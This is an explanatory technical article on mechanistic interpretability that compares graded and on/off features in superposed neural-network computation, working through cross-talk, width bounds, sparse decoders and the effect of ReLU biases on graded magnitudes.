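# Graded versus on/off features in superposed computation

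## What are graded and on/off features, and why does the difference matter?

A neural network processes an input through a series of layers, each of which computes a new list of numbers, called activations, from the previous list. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out which algorithms trained networks run, describe these lists in terms of features. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a text being in French or a picture containing a dog's snout. On any input, each feature has a magnitude, a number that is 0 when the property is absent. An on/off feature, also called boolean or binary, has only two possible magnitudes, 0 and 1. A graded feature has a magnitude that varies continuously when the feature is active.

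Token identity is a natural on/off property, because the current token (the word or piece of a word that a language model takes in as one unit) either is "Paris" or is not. Sentiment strength is naturally graded, since "decent", "good" and "superb" all express praise but in different amounts.

The difference matters because features have continuous magnitudes in the best-known model of how networks store them, while most of the mathematics of how networks could compute with many stored features covers only features that are 0 or 1. A proof about on/off features does not automatically hold for a network in which the same feature has magnitude 0.3 on one input and 0.9 on the next.

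### Features as directions

The picture that most of this work shares comes from *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), by Elhage, Hume and colleagues at Anthropic and Harvard. Each feature i has a direction w_i in the space of activations. The activation vector h is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the magnitude of its feature:

h = f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + … + f_m w_m

Here m is the number of features and d is the number of dimensions of h. The features are usually complicated functions of the input; only the step from their magnitudes to the activations is linear. Part of the evidence for this linearity comes from word embeddings, the vectors that language models assign to words, where the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". Elhage and colleagues also argue that a simple layer naturally produces linear representations, since a neuron whose weights form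 a template gives a larger output the better the input matches it. By that argument, magnitudes are continuous by default, and restricting them to 0 or 1 requires a further mechanism.

A d-dimensional space can hold only d mutually perpendicular directions, but far more that are nearly perpendicular. In superposition, the number of features m is larger than d, so some feature directions must overlap. This can work when features are sparse, meaning that only a small number k of the m features are active on any one input, because overlapping features are then rarely active together.

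A later layer recovers a feature's value by taking a weighted sum of the activations, called a readout. It often then applies a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged. The simplest readout for feature i is the dot product of h with w_i. Other active features whose directions overlap with w_i also contribute to this dot product, and their unwanted contribution is called interference.

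Suppose two features have directions w_1 = (1, 0) and w_2 = (0.6, 0.8) in a plane. Both directions have length 1, and their dot product is 0.6. Overlap in a plane is unavoidable only with a third feature, but two are enough to show the effect. The readout of feature 1 is the first coordinate of h.

| f_1 | f_2 | h | Readout of feature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | (1, 0) | 1 |
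| 0 | 1 | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 |
| 1 | 1 | (1.6, 0.8) | 1.6 |
| 0.6 | 0 | (0.6, 0) | 0.6 |

If both features are on/off, only the first four rows can occur, and a cut-off at 0.8 always gives the right answer for feature 1, despite an interference of 0.6. Graded magnitudes add cases like the last row, where the cut-off fails. A readout of 0.6 may now come from feature 1 at magnitude 0.6, or from feature 2 at full strength with feature 1 absent, and no rule based on this readout alone can tell which. A decoder that also used the readout of feature 2 could separate the two cases, since that readout is 0.36 in the first and 1 in the second. So h still contains the information, but it is harder to extract.

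### Two modelling habits

In the main experiment of Elhage and colleagues, each feature's magnitude is 0 with a fixed probability and otherwise drawn uniformly from between 0 and 1. A small network compresses the m magnitudes into d dimensions and is trained to reconstruct them through a ReLU readout. Training penalises the squared difference between the true and reconstructed values, so an output of 0.9 for a true value of 0.4 counts as an error even though the feature is present in both. Elhage and colleagues call the uniform distribution arbitrary and say that an exponential or power-law distribution would also be very natural.

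Continuous values suited the purpose in other ways. The paper treats each feature as a neuron in an imagined larger network with one neuron per feature, and neurons have continuous outputs. Squared error is also easy to minimise by gradient descent, the standard training method. The paper's one experiment on computing in superposition, rather than just storing features, depends on values other than 0 and 1. The network has to output the absolute value of each feature, with values drawn from between −1 and 1. If the inputs were only 0 and 1, they would already equal their absolute values, leaving nothing to compute. With 100 features and 40 neurons, the trained network computed useful approximations on shared neurons once the features were sparse enough.

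Olah, who co-wrote the toy-model paper, adopted the on/off simplification less than eight months later in *Distributed Representations* (2023). This informal note compares several ways a few neurons could encode coloured shapes, using examples from Thorpe (1989). It considers only neurons that are either active or inactive because this "significantly simplifies the space of possibilities". The note still touches on graded variation, since one drawback Olah lists for the most compressed code is that it generally cannot represent objects between the listed ones, such as a purple square with rounded corners.

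Theorists then defined features as on/off. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) define a feature as a function that assigns 0 or 1 to each input, and the network must compute logical functions of these features, beginning with the AND of every pair. They call a set of features epsilon-linearly represented if a linear readout comes within epsilon of each feature's value on every allowed input, whereas the toy models minimise an error averaged over inputs. This condition could apply to any real-valued feature, but it is much more useful when the values are 0 and 1, because rounding the readout then gives the exact value if epsilon is below one half. For a graded feature, the readout leaves an uncertainty of epsilon in either direction, which rounding cannot remove. When Hänni and colleagues restate the toy models' criterion for comparison,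 they do so for binary features, so the restated version no longer covers how much of a feature is present.

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, likewise treat an input as a record of which features are active. They defend this choice by arguing that Boolean functions give a model of neural computation that is simple enough to analyse but still includes the central difficulty of managing interference. They also argue that computing many Boolean functions in parallel resembles what a network layer does, and that this setting lets researchers use tools from algorithms and complexity theory. They add that Boolean logic may be a building block of real computations, for example in vision, where a network has to detect particular combinations of simpler features.

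Two of Adler and Shavit's results depend on features being on/off. They prove their lower bound by counting. There are finitely many ways to choose a list of logical functions of m on/off inputs, and a network design that can implement any of them needs enough parameters to distinguish them. They conclude that computing m′ new features takes at least on the order of √(m′ log m′) neurons, under mild assumptions about the layers and the precision of the weights. Functions of continuous inputs can't be counted this way unless one first fixes a precision. Their constructions also use the on/off restriction, to remove error. After decompression each value lies close to 0 or 1, so a threshold at one half restores it exactly and the next layer can start from inputs without error.

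Recent work on computation has kept the habit of assuming on/off features. *Compressed Computation* (2025) studies small networks trained on the all-pairs AND task. It offers one reading of its results in which a linear readout can approximate any boolean circuit over sparse binary features, provided their directions are sufficiently random. *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) derives sharp thresholds for the number of dimensions that logic gates need, again for sparse boolean inputs. Theory about storage is less restricted. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists a theorem by Garg and colleagues on linear readouts that covers every input with at most k active features and values anywhere between −1 and 1. The number of dimensions it requires grows roughly with k² and with the logarithm of m. The same list's entry for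 computation concerns families of boolean functions. The gap between the two habits is therefore widest in work on how networks make new features out of old ones.

### Three meanings of "graded"

Calling a feature graded can mean that its magnitude varies, that a later layer can read the variation, or that the network uses it. Evidence for one of these claims is not necessarily evidence for another.

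Whether a feature is graded or on/off depends on the values that f_i takes across inputs, and intuition about the property it represents is an unreliable guide. A network could encode the strength of a sentiment with several on/off features, such as one for mild praise and another for strong praise. It could also give the feature for the token "Paris" a magnitude that varies with context, even though a token either is "Paris" or isn't.

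How well a feature can be read depends on the interference and on the kind of readout available. Shi and colleagues give a small example in which two on/off features are stored along opposite directions in a single dimension. When the features are rare, a ReLU readout recovers almost all of each feature's variance, but the best linear readout recovers only half. The survey therefore treats a feature as accessible only relative to a stated class of decoders.

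Variance recovered is an especially misleading measure for graded features because it combines whether a feature is active with how strongly it is active. Suppose a rare feature follows the toy models' distribution, uniform between 0 and 1 when active. A readout that detected only whether the feature was active, and guessed 0.5 whenever it was, would account for about three quarters of the variance but carry no information about degree. A fairer test measures the error only on inputs where the feature is active.

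Showing that a network uses a feature is harder than showing that the feature is readable. Hänni and colleagues prove that a sufficiently wide layer with random, untrained weights makes the ANDs of its inputs readable, even though no later layer has learned to use them. They conclude that a direction that explains a high share of the variance, such as 80 per cent, may be weak evidence that a model uses the corresponding concept. Shi and colleagues say a feature is causally used only if changing it in an experiment changes the network's behaviour through the expected route.

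To test whether a network uses a feature's degree, an experimenter has to change the feature's magnitude from one non-zero value to another, such as from 0.4 to 0.8, and look for a corresponding change in the output. Setting the feature to 0 can show that the network depends on its presence, but an on/off feature would also pass that test. A model whose only task is to label reviews as positive or negative might hold the strength of the praise in a readable form and still treat "good" and "superb" alike.

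### The limitation in the theorists' own words

The researchers who developed the on/off theory acknowledge that it leaves out graded features. Hänni and colleagues list binary features first among its limitations. They think it plausible that features with more than two discrete values, or with continuous values, "occur commonly in real neural networks", and they call for extending the theory to cover them. Adler and Shavit concede that their focus on structured boolean functions and strong sparsity "does not fully capture the continuous nature of modern models".

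Three of the Hänni paper's four authors had raised a broader doubt in earlier, informal notes on the same construction. They expected boolean computation to explain only part of what networks do, and thought it possible that most computations are continuous. Their examples of likely boolean computation were circuits that detect a particular pair of adjacent tokens, and induction heads, which are components that continue a pattern seen earlier in the text. One reader replied with a firmer guess that most computation is closer to continuous. The reader doubted that even these two examples occur cleanly inside language models, but admitted to not having studied either in detail. Neither side offered measurements to support its view.

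The notes also suggest a way graded values could arise from on/off ones. An attention head, the part of a language model that moves information between positions in a text, often takes a weighted average over several earlier tokens. If a feature has magnitude 1 at one of those positions and 0 at the others, and the head gives that position a weight of 0.3, the feature arrives with magnitude 0.3.

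## How do varying magnitudes change interference?

For a given set of directions, the interference between on/off features depends only on which features are active. When magnitudes vary, it also depends on how strongly each one is active, so one strong feature can interfere more than a dozen weak ones.

A linear readout of feature i can use a direction v_i that differs from w_i. Shi and colleagues separate such a readout into a signal and the interference, which they call cross-talk:

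v_i · h = (v_i · w_i) f_i + Σ_{j≠i} (v_i · w_j) f_j

The first term is the signal and the sum is the cross-talk. If all directions have length 1 and the readout uses the feature's own direction (v_i = w_i), the signal equals f_i and the cross-talk is the whole error.

### The size of cross-talk

Suppose that the feature directions are random unit vectors, independent of one another and of the magnitudes. The dot product of two such vectors averages 0. Its square averages 1/d, because the squared coordinates of a unit vector sum to 1 and all d coordinates are alike. The contributions of different features are uncorrelated, so their variances add:

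variance of cross-talk = (1/d) Σ_{j≠i} f_j²

The standard deviation is therefore about ‖f‖/√d, where ‖f‖ is the Euclidean norm of the magnitudes, the square root of the sum of their squares. (Strictly, the norm leaves out the feature being read.)

When k on/off features are active, ‖f‖ equals √k and the cross-talk is about √(k/d). If the k active features instead have magnitudes uniform between 0 and 1, as in the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, the squared magnitudes average 1/3. The cross-talk is then about √(k/(3d)), which is smaller than for on/off features by a factor of about 1.7.

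This reduction does not make the readout more accurate relative to the signal, because the signal shrinks too. A uniform feature has a root-mean-square magnitude of 1/√3, so the ratio of cross-talk to typical signal is still √(k/d). The same ratio holds for any distribution, provided the active magnitudes are drawn from it independently. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, points out that rescaling the whole activation vector, as normalisation layers do, does not help either, because it multiplies signal and cross-talk by the same constant.

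The distribution of magnitudes affects which features interference affects most. Active on/off features all have the same signal and the same typical error. Graded features also have nearly the same typical error as each other, but that error is larger relative to the signal when the feature is weak. The table shows this for 30 active features in 1,000 dimensions.

| Magnitude when active | Root-mean-square magnitude | Standard deviation of cross-talk | Share of active features weaker than that |
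|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 1 | 0.17 | None |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | 0.58 | 0.10 | 10% |
| Exponential with mean 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.12 | 22% |

An average error hides these differences. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, prove that the expected squared cross-talk of a linear readout depends on the magnitudes only through their second moments, the averages of the products f_i f_j. With random directions, only the averages of the squares matter. A feature active on 3% of inputs, with uniform magnitudes, then adds as much squared cross-talk on average as an on/off feature active on 1%.

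Random directions, which stand in for trained ones here, are close to the best possible by this average measure. If every readout has a gain of 1, meaning v_i · w_i = 1, the mean squared overlap between readouts and other features is at least (m − d)/(d(m − 1)), which is close to 1/d when m is much larger than d. Borobia and colleagues compared various sets of directions with this minimum, giving each set its best linear readout. Random sets had 1.0000 to 1.0005 times the minimum overlap. The 40 sets they measured from released models had 1.0055 to 1.2018 times the minimum. Of these, 24 came from sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rebuild a model's activations from a few active units. Even the highest figure corresponds to a standard deviation only about 10% above the random case. However, the measure weights all pairs of features equally, including pairs that never occur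 together, so interference on real inputs could be larger or smaller.

The condition on the gain matters especially for graded features. Shi and colleagues show that for m uncorrelated features of equal variance, with directions spread evenly in d dimensions, an optimised linear readout has a total squared error m/d times smaller than the plain dot product. But this optimised readout is the plain dot product multiplied by d/m. With ten times as many features as dimensions, a feature of magnitude 0.8 would give a signal of 0.08. The error falls because most features are absent on most inputs, and shrinking every readout towards 0 reduces the error on absent features. A later layer can still detect on/off features by lowering its cut-off, but to recover the magnitude of a graded feature it has to scale the readout up again, which scales the cross-talk up too.

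### One strong feature among weak ones

The norm ‖f‖ gives large magnitudes extra weight because it squares them. A useful summary is the effective number of interfering features:

N_eff = (Σ f_j²) / (max f_j²)

The effective number of active features, N_eff, is the number of features, all as strong as the strongest one present, that would produce the same cross-talk. For on/off features, it equals k, the number of active features. For 30 active features, it averages about 11 if their magnitudes are uniformly distributed and about 4 if they are exponentially distributed. In d dimensions, the standard deviation of the cross-talk is √(N_eff/d) times the magnitude of the strongest feature. A feature with one tenth of that magnitude therefore has ten times the relative error of the strongest feature.

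In a network with 10,000 features in 400 dimensions, an input might activate one feature at magnitude 1 and nine others at magnitude 0.1. The squared magnitudes sum to 1.09, so N_eff is 1.09. This input causes about as much interference as one with only the first feature active.

| Feature being read | Active features | Standard deviation of cross-talk | Relative to the feature's magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
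| Strong, at 1 | One strong, nine weak | 0.015 | 1.5% |
| Weak, at 0.1 | One strong, nine weak | 0.052 | 52% |
| Weak, at 0.1 | Nine weak only | 0.014 | 14% |
| On/off, at 1 | Ten on/off | 0.15 | 15% |

Without the strong feature, the nine weak features are about as readable, relative to their size, as ten on/off features. Adding the strong feature nearly quadruples their error, while the strong feature itself is far easier to read than any on/off feature. The weak features are also hard to distinguish from absent ones. By the bell-curve approximation, about 280 of the 9,990 absent features have a readout above 0.1 on this input, compared with four or five of the nine weak features.

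Almost all of this error comes from the overlap of each readout direction with the strong feature. A decoder that first identified the strong feature could subtract its contribution from h and then read the weak features with an error of 14%. A fixed linear readout cannot do this because it applies the same weights whatever else is active.

### The width needed for a given precision

To read all m features to within δ on a given input, the largest of m cross-talk terms has to stay below δ. For random directions, the probability that one term reaches δ is at most 2 exp(−dδ²/(2‖f‖²)), the kind of bound that a bell curve with variance ‖f‖²/d satisfies. Adding this probability over all m features, and requiring the total to be at most η, gives a sufficient width:

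d ≥ (2‖f‖²/δ²) ln(2m/η)

For a fixed η and large m, this is roughly 2‖f‖² ln m / δ². Vompa proves the version with k in place of ‖f‖², which holds for any magnitudes between −1 and 1 because ‖f‖² is then at most k. In simulations with 2 to 24 active features of magnitude 1, in 64 to 512 dimensions, a bell-curve estimate closely matched the observed failure rates when failures were rare.

Graded magnitudes reduce interference, but they have to be read more precisely. Suppose that 30 of 100,000 features are active and the readout may fail on 1% of inputs. If the features are on/off, rounding removes any error below 0.5, and by the formula about 4,000 dimensions are enough. If the magnitudes are uniform between 0 and 1, ‖f‖² falls from 30 to about 10, which would cut the width to a third at the same tolerance. But a readout with that tolerance is useless for graded values, because always guessing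 0.5 does as well. Reading the values to within 0.1 takes about 34,000 dimensions. Uniform magnitudes need more dimensions than on/off features once the tolerance is below about 0.29.

These widths grow only in proportion to k because they allow rare failures. Vompa's guarantee applies to an active set chosen independently of the directions. The overlaps then have random signs and partly cancel, so k overlaps of size 1/√d sum to about √(k/d). But some inputs may activate k features whose overlaps with w_i all have the same sign. Those overlaps sum to about k/√d, and keeping that sum below a fixed error takes a width proportional to k².

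### Reading every input correctly

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) show in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* that this quadratic scaling is nearly unavoidable if every linear readout must be within ε of the true value for every vector in [−1, 1]^m with at most k non-zero entries.

The upper bound uses coherence, the largest overlap between any two feature directions. If every overlap is below ε/k, then k active features of magnitude at most 1 cannot produce cross-talk above k · ε/k = ε. A width of order k² log m / ε² is sufficient because m random directions then have all their overlaps below ε/k.

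The lower bound is of order (k²/log k) · log(m/k) at fixed ε, provided that ε is larger than about k^{3/2}√5/√m. It applies even if the readout directions differ from the feature directions, so clever choices of readout cannot avoid it. The proof runs as follows:

1. Arrange the products v_i · w_j in an m-by-m table. Each diagonal entry has to be close to 1, so that a feature active alone reads correctly. The table has rank at most d, because all the directions lie in d dimensions.
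2. A theorem by Alon shows that a table of low rank with diagonal entries near 1 must have a large entry somewhere off the diagonal. Applied to smaller tables, it shows that if d is too small, every sufficiently large group of features contains a pair with an overlap above ε/k.
3. Turán's theorem, a result about graphs, then implies that so many such pairs exist that some feature has an overlap above ε/k with at least 2k others.
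4. At least k of those 2k overlaps share a sign. On an input where exactly those k features have magnitude 1, the cross-talk exceeds ε.

The last step uses an on/off input, and the argument does not use intermediate magnitudes. They could not make the worst case worse, because a weighted sum reaches its extremes when each magnitude is at one end of its range. Borobia and colleagues prove a related result about linear decision rules. If interfering features can take any value between some minimum and 1, they can form the same mixtures as on/off vectors, so a linear rule that tolerates all on/off interference also tolerates graded interference. The same does not hold for a graded target, because a feature at an arbitrarily small magnitude is indistinguishable from an absent one.

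On/off features also require a width that grows roughly quadratically with the number of active features, even though their readouts need only fall on the correct side of a threshold, not give an accurate value. Garg and colleagues prove this in their Theorem 12. Suppose that all features are 0 or 1, and that for every input with at most k active features, the readout of feature i exceeds some threshold t_i exactly when the feature is present. For k below √m, the width must again be at least of order (k²/log k) · log(m/k). The bound still holds after adding a bias and a ReLU, or any other activation function that never decreases, because if a threshold separates present from absent features after such a function, some threshold also separates them before it.

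On/off magnitudes do not remove the quadratic dependence on k, but they allow a larger error tolerance ε. The upper bound on width contains a factor of 1/ε², and on/off features can keep ε just below one half at any scale. With the same construction, reading graded values to within 0.05 requires about 100 times the width. Reducing the dependence on k itself requires either allowing the network to fail on some inputs or using a more powerful decoder than a single linear map.

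### Decoders that exploit sparsity

Compressed sensing, the study of how to recover sparse vectors from few measurements, provides such decoders. The standard one, basis pursuit, picks the list of magnitudes with the smallest sum of absolute values among all those that would produce the observed h. Garg and colleagues restate the classical result that, for suitable directions, this exactly recovers every real vector with at most k non-zero entries, at a width of order k log(m/k). Graded features need no extra width here, because the decoder solves for all the active magnitudes together and does not treat the other features as noise.

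Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, explain why the magnitudes are recoverable at all. They assume that, for some constant γ above 0, the directions map every vector v with at most 2k non-zero entries to an activation vector of length at least γ‖v‖. Suppose two different lists of magnitudes, each with at most k non-zero entries, gave the same h. Their difference would be a non-zero vector with at most 2k non-zero entries that maps to 0, contradicting the assumption. This argument doesn't depend on the size of the magnitudes or the gaps between them.

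When the assumption fails, graded features lose more information than on/off ones. Shi and colleagues consider three feature directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, which sum to 0. All three features at equal strength therefore give the same activation vector, h, as no features at all. Among the eight possible on/off inputs, these are the only two that give the same h. With graded magnitudes, adding the same amount to all three features never changes h, so infinitely many pairs of inputs give the same h, such as (0.5, 0, 0) and (0.8, 0.3, 0.3).

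The gap between decoders is largest for weak features. Fletcher, Rangan and Goyal (2008), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions on Sparsity Pattern Recovery*, analysed the simplest way to find the active features, which is to take the k largest dot products. For random directions and negligible noise, this works once the width exceeds about

8 (‖f‖²/f_min²) ln(m − k)

where f_min is the smallest active magnitude. The weakest feature therefore sets the width. Lasso, a method that trades reconstruction error against the sum of absolute values, needs only about 2k ln(m − k) + k + 1, provided that the weakest feature is not vanishingly small compared with the average. These formulas hold in the limit of large m and k, but the example of one strong and nine weak features illustrates the difference. There ‖f‖²/f_min² is 109, and the formulas give about 8,000 dimensions for the dot products and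 about 200 for lasso. Fletcher and colleagues conclude that lasso's main benefit at low noise is its ability to detect small values.

Noise limits every decoder, including lasso. Fletcher and colleagues prove that even an exhaustive search fails below a certain width, which depends on how strong the weakest feature is relative to the noise. In their setting, where noise of fixed size affects each activation, the condition implies that no matter how many dimensions there are, the weakest feature must be at least √(2 ln(m − k)) times as strong as the noise along a single direction, or about 4.3 times for 10,000 features.

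Matching pursuit, which subtracts strong features one at a time, is a simpler way to exploit varied magnitudes. It works well when magnitudes fall off steeply, because each feature then stands out clearly from those that remain. Vompa tested sparse autoencoders built on this idea by replacing a model's activations with their reconstructions and measuring how much the model's loss rose. At one layer of the language model Qwen3-4B, the loss rose by 0.041 with matching pursuit and 0.100 with an ordinary single-step encoder. Another method, which repeatedly corrects all the magnitudes together, achieved 0.098 at best. In the image model CLIP, where the magnitudes were more even, both iterative methods cut the rise from 0.056 to between 0.020 and 0.029. Vompa attributes the contrast between the models to their different distributions of magnitudes. This explanation fits the arithmetic of the strong-feature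 example, but a comparison of one layer in each of two models cannot exclude other causes.

These results concern what a decoder can recover from activations, but a network may not contain such a decoder. A single layer applies one linear map and a simple activation function, so the quadratic bound applies to it. Several layers could run an iterative procedure, but Vompa acknowledges that the extent to which language models do this is unknown.

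### How many bits a graded value needs

Elhage and colleagues interpret the compressed-sensing width in terms of information. If each of m features is active with probability p, then k is about pm, and k log(m/k) becomes pm · log(1/p). The factor log(1/p) is the surprisal, or information content, of a feature being active. The expression therefore measures information about which features are active and contains no term for their magnitudes.

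Recording the magnitudes of active features takes relatively few bits beyond those needed to record which features are active. To record a value between 0 and 1 to within δ, we can divide the range into 1/(2δ) equal intervals and record which one contains it, which takes log₂(1/(2δ)) bits. A precision of 0.05 needs 10 intervals, or 3.3 bits, and a precision of 0.005 needs 6.6 bits. Recording which 30 of 100,000 features are active takes about 390 bits. Recording their magnitudes to within 0.05 adds about 100 bits, for a total of about 490.

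The number of dimensions these bits require depends on the precision of the activations. Shi and colleagues note that if each activation lies between −R and R, and values must be at least r apart to be distinguishable, then d activations can carry at most d · log₂(1 + 2R/r) bits. At four bits per activation, 390 bits need at least 98 dimensions and 490 bits need at least 123.

If precision is unlimited, bit counts give no lower bound on width, and on/off features have an extreme advantage over graded ones. A single dimension can hold any number of on/off features if feature i has weight 2^(−i), because the binary digits of the sum h show which features are active. This fails for graded features because different magnitudes can give the same sum. For example, h = 0.5 could mean that feature 1 has magnitude 1, or that feature 1 has magnitude 0.5 and feature 2 has magnitude 1. In general, k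 graded magnitudes can vary independently, so a linear map into fewer than k dimensions must send some different combinations of magnitudes to the same point.

At realistic precision, graded values need more width mainly because they are read linearly, not because they contain more information. Adding one bit of precision per value means halving δ. For 30 active features, this adds only 30 bits of information in total, but it quadruples the width given by the formula for a linear readout.

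## What does a ReLU threshold do to a graded value?

A linear readout passes all its interference on to the next layer. The toy models of Elhage and colleagues add a ReLU, which can remove interference from absent features but can also shrink or delete the magnitudes of active ones. Their full readout is

f̂ = ReLU(WᵀW f + b)

Here f lists the m magnitudes, the columns of W are the feature directions, and b contains one constant per feature, its bias. For a single feature this works out as

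f̂_i = ReLU(‖w_i‖² f_i + Σ_{j≠i} (w_i · w_j) f_j + b_i)

Each feature's signal, cross-talk and bias add up to a total. The ReLU outputs zero if that total is zero or negative, but above zero the output still varies with the size of the total.

### Three features in a plane

When the biases are 0, the ReLU removes all negative cross-talk from the outputs of absent features. Shi and colleagues use three unit directions 120 degrees apart, so any two have a dot product of −1/2. If only feature 1 is active, at magnitude t, the three totals are t, −t/2 and −t/2. The ReLU replaces the two negative totals with 0, so the output is exactly (t, 0, 0). Three graded features can therefore share two dimensions without error, as long as only one is active at a time.

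When several features are active, the total for feature i is 3/2 times the difference between f_i and the average of the three magnitudes. A feature registers only if it is stronger than that average.

| Magnitudes | Output |
|---|---|
| (0.4, 0, 0) | (0.4, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| (1, 0.6, 0) | (0.7, 0.1, 0) |
| (1, 0.4, 0) | (0.8, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) |

If the features are on/off and at most two are active, a later layer can repair the output by treating any positive value as 1. This does not work for graded features. When two are active, both come out too small, and the weaker one disappears if it is at most half as strong as the other. Three features with equal values give no output because their directions cancel.

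Some of this loss comes from the readout, not the storage. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) use the same three directions for red, green and blue in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, and note that every mix of at most two of these colours has its own point in the plane. The activation vector for (1, 0.4, 0) therefore determines the value 0.4, although the ReLU readout outputs 0 for that feature.

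### Two features on one line

We can calculate the average loss for an antipodal pair, which stores two features in opposite directions along one dimension. The activation is h = f_1 − f_2, and the readouts are ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). Both readouts are exact when at most one feature is active. If both features are active, at magnitudes a and b with a larger than b, the outputs are a − b and 0. Each output is too low by b, so the total squared error is 2b², which depends only on the smaller magnitude.

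If each feature is active independently with probability p, both are active with probability p². When two on/off features are both active, the smaller magnitude is always 1, so the expected error is 2p². For magnitudes uniform between 0 and 1, the square of the smaller one averages 1/6, so the expected error is p²/3.

The alternative is to store one feature exactly and output 0 for the other. The loss is then p for on/off features and p/3 for uniform ones.

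| Magnitude when active | Error when sharing | Error when storing one | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 2p² | p | 2p |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | p²/3 | p/3 | p |
| Exponential with mean μ | μ²p² | 2μ²p | p/2 |

By this measure, sharing a dimension adds relatively less error for graded features. On/off features are the worst case, because the smaller of two magnitudes is as large as a typical one only if magnitudes never vary. Shi and colleagues point out that a network could reduce its error on the missing feature by outputting the feature's mean instead of 0. Compared with that approach, sharing has lower error when p is below 1/3 for on/off features and below 4/7 for uniform ones.

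The lower squared error does not mean that graded features are easier to recover. With on/off features, the only states that share a value of h are both features active and neither active. With graded features, h = 0.3 could mean that feature 1 is active alone at 0.3, or that it is at 0.8 and feature 2 is at 0.5. When both features are active, the readout always sets the weaker one to zero, which adds relatively little squared error because the weaker value has the smaller square.

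### What a negative bias does

Without a bias, any positive overlap between directions produces false outputs for absent features. Elhage and colleagues explain that a negative bias can prevent this by pushing small positive cross-talk below 0, where the ReLU removes it.

The same bias also reduces real signals. With directions of length 1, a bias of −θ and no cross-talk, the output for feature i is f_i − θ if f_i exceeds θ, and 0 otherwise. An on/off feature comes out as 1 − θ when it is on and 0 when it is off, so dividing by 1 − θ restores it exactly. The network can build this rescaling into W and b, so it needs no extra step.

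For a graded feature, the rescaled output is (f_i − θ)/(1 − θ), which is correct only at magnitude 1. If θ is 0.2, a magnitude of 0.6 becomes 0.5 and a magnitude of 0.3 becomes 0.125. Adding the lost 0.2 back in the next layer would correct the features above the threshold, but it would also give every absent feature a value of 0.2. Further nonlinear steps could separate the features above the threshold from the absent ones, but could not restore magnitudes below 0.2, which the ReLU has already turned into 0.

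Trained toy models show these distortions when they have to store more features. In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) derived an exact formula for the average squared error when exactly one feature is active, with a magnitude drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. For six features in two dimensions, they showed that regular polygons are critical points, where the slope of the error is 0 and training can stall or settle. The first three columns below are based on their solutions, and the others come from putting those numbers into the readout.

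| Features stored | Length of each direction | Bias | Weakest magnitude that registers | Output for 0.5 | Output for 1 | False output of each neighbour when a feature is at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0 | Any | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.17 | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.40 | 1.09 | 0.14 |
| 6 | 1.32 | −0.62 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 1.13 | 0.25 |

The longer directions partly compensate for the bias, so the readout underestimates weak features and overestimates strong ones. The hexagon deletes 35% of all active values. Its average error is still lower than the pentagon's (0.048 against 0.069) because the pentagon leaves out the sixth feature.

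On/off features would not face this trade-off. In a hexagon with directions of length √2 and biases of −1, an active feature gets a total of 2 − 1 = 1. Its neighbours get 1 − 1 = 0, and the other three features get negative totals, which the ReLU sets to 0, so recovery is exact. The same approach works for any number of distinct directions of equal length if at most one feature is active and the activations are precise enough. The bias cancels the largest overlap, and longer directions restore the active feature to 1.

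To recover a graded feature exactly at every magnitude, the readout needs directions of length 1 and biases of 0, since otherwise the output does not equal f_i. No two directions can then have a positive dot product. At most 2d non-zero vectors in d dimensions meet this condition, so the readout can recover a lone graded feature exactly only if there are at most 2d features. The four-feature square in the table reaches this limit.

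The limit applies because the readout reuses the feature directions. If each feature can be read out along a different direction from the one that stores it, three dimensions are enough for any number of graded features, again with one active at a time. One solution stores feature i along (cos φ_i, sin φ_i, 1), with a different angle φ_i for each feature. Its readout direction is proportional to (cos φ_i, sin φ_i, −c), where c is the cosine of the smallest gap between angles. The third coordinate acts as a threshold that rises and falls with the feature's magnitude, unlike a fixed bias. But when several features are active, this threshold rises with their sum, so strong features still suppress weak ones.

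A fixed bias is most useful when all positive overlaps have about the same maximum. In an informal note, *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) trained the same kind of model with each feature active on only 0.1% of inputs. The overlaps formed no regular shape but stayed below a common ceiling. A bias slightly larger than that ceiling would remove all the cross-talk that any single feature causes, but it would also delete weak features up to a similar level.

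### The minimum-magnitude condition

In a wide layer, many small overlaps contribute to the cross-talk. For random unit directions, the cross-talk approximately follows a bell curve with standard deviation ‖f‖/√d. The bias has to be large enough to keep the outputs for absent features at zero, but small enough that the output for the weakest active feature stays above zero.

Suppose that every active feature has a magnitude of at least a. With a threshold of a/2, the readout identifies all the active features if no cross-talk exceeds a/2 in size. The largest of m values from a bell curve is typically about √(2 ln m) standard deviations, so the condition is

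√(2 ln m) · ‖f‖/√d ≤ a/2

Solving for the width gives almost the same formula that Fletcher and colleagues proved for taking the k largest dot products:

d ≥ 8‖f‖² ln m / a²

For k active on/off features, ‖f‖² equals k and a equals 1, so the width is 8k ln m. For graded features, the width is 8k ln m times the mean square of the active magnitudes, divided by a². The table shows the result for 20 active features out of one million.

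| Magnitude when active | Width relative to on/off | Width |
|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 1 | 2,200 |
| Uniform between 0.5 and 1 | 2.3 | 5,200 |
| Uniform between 0.2 and 1 | 10 | 23,000 |
| Uniform between 0.1 and 1 | 37 | 82,000 |
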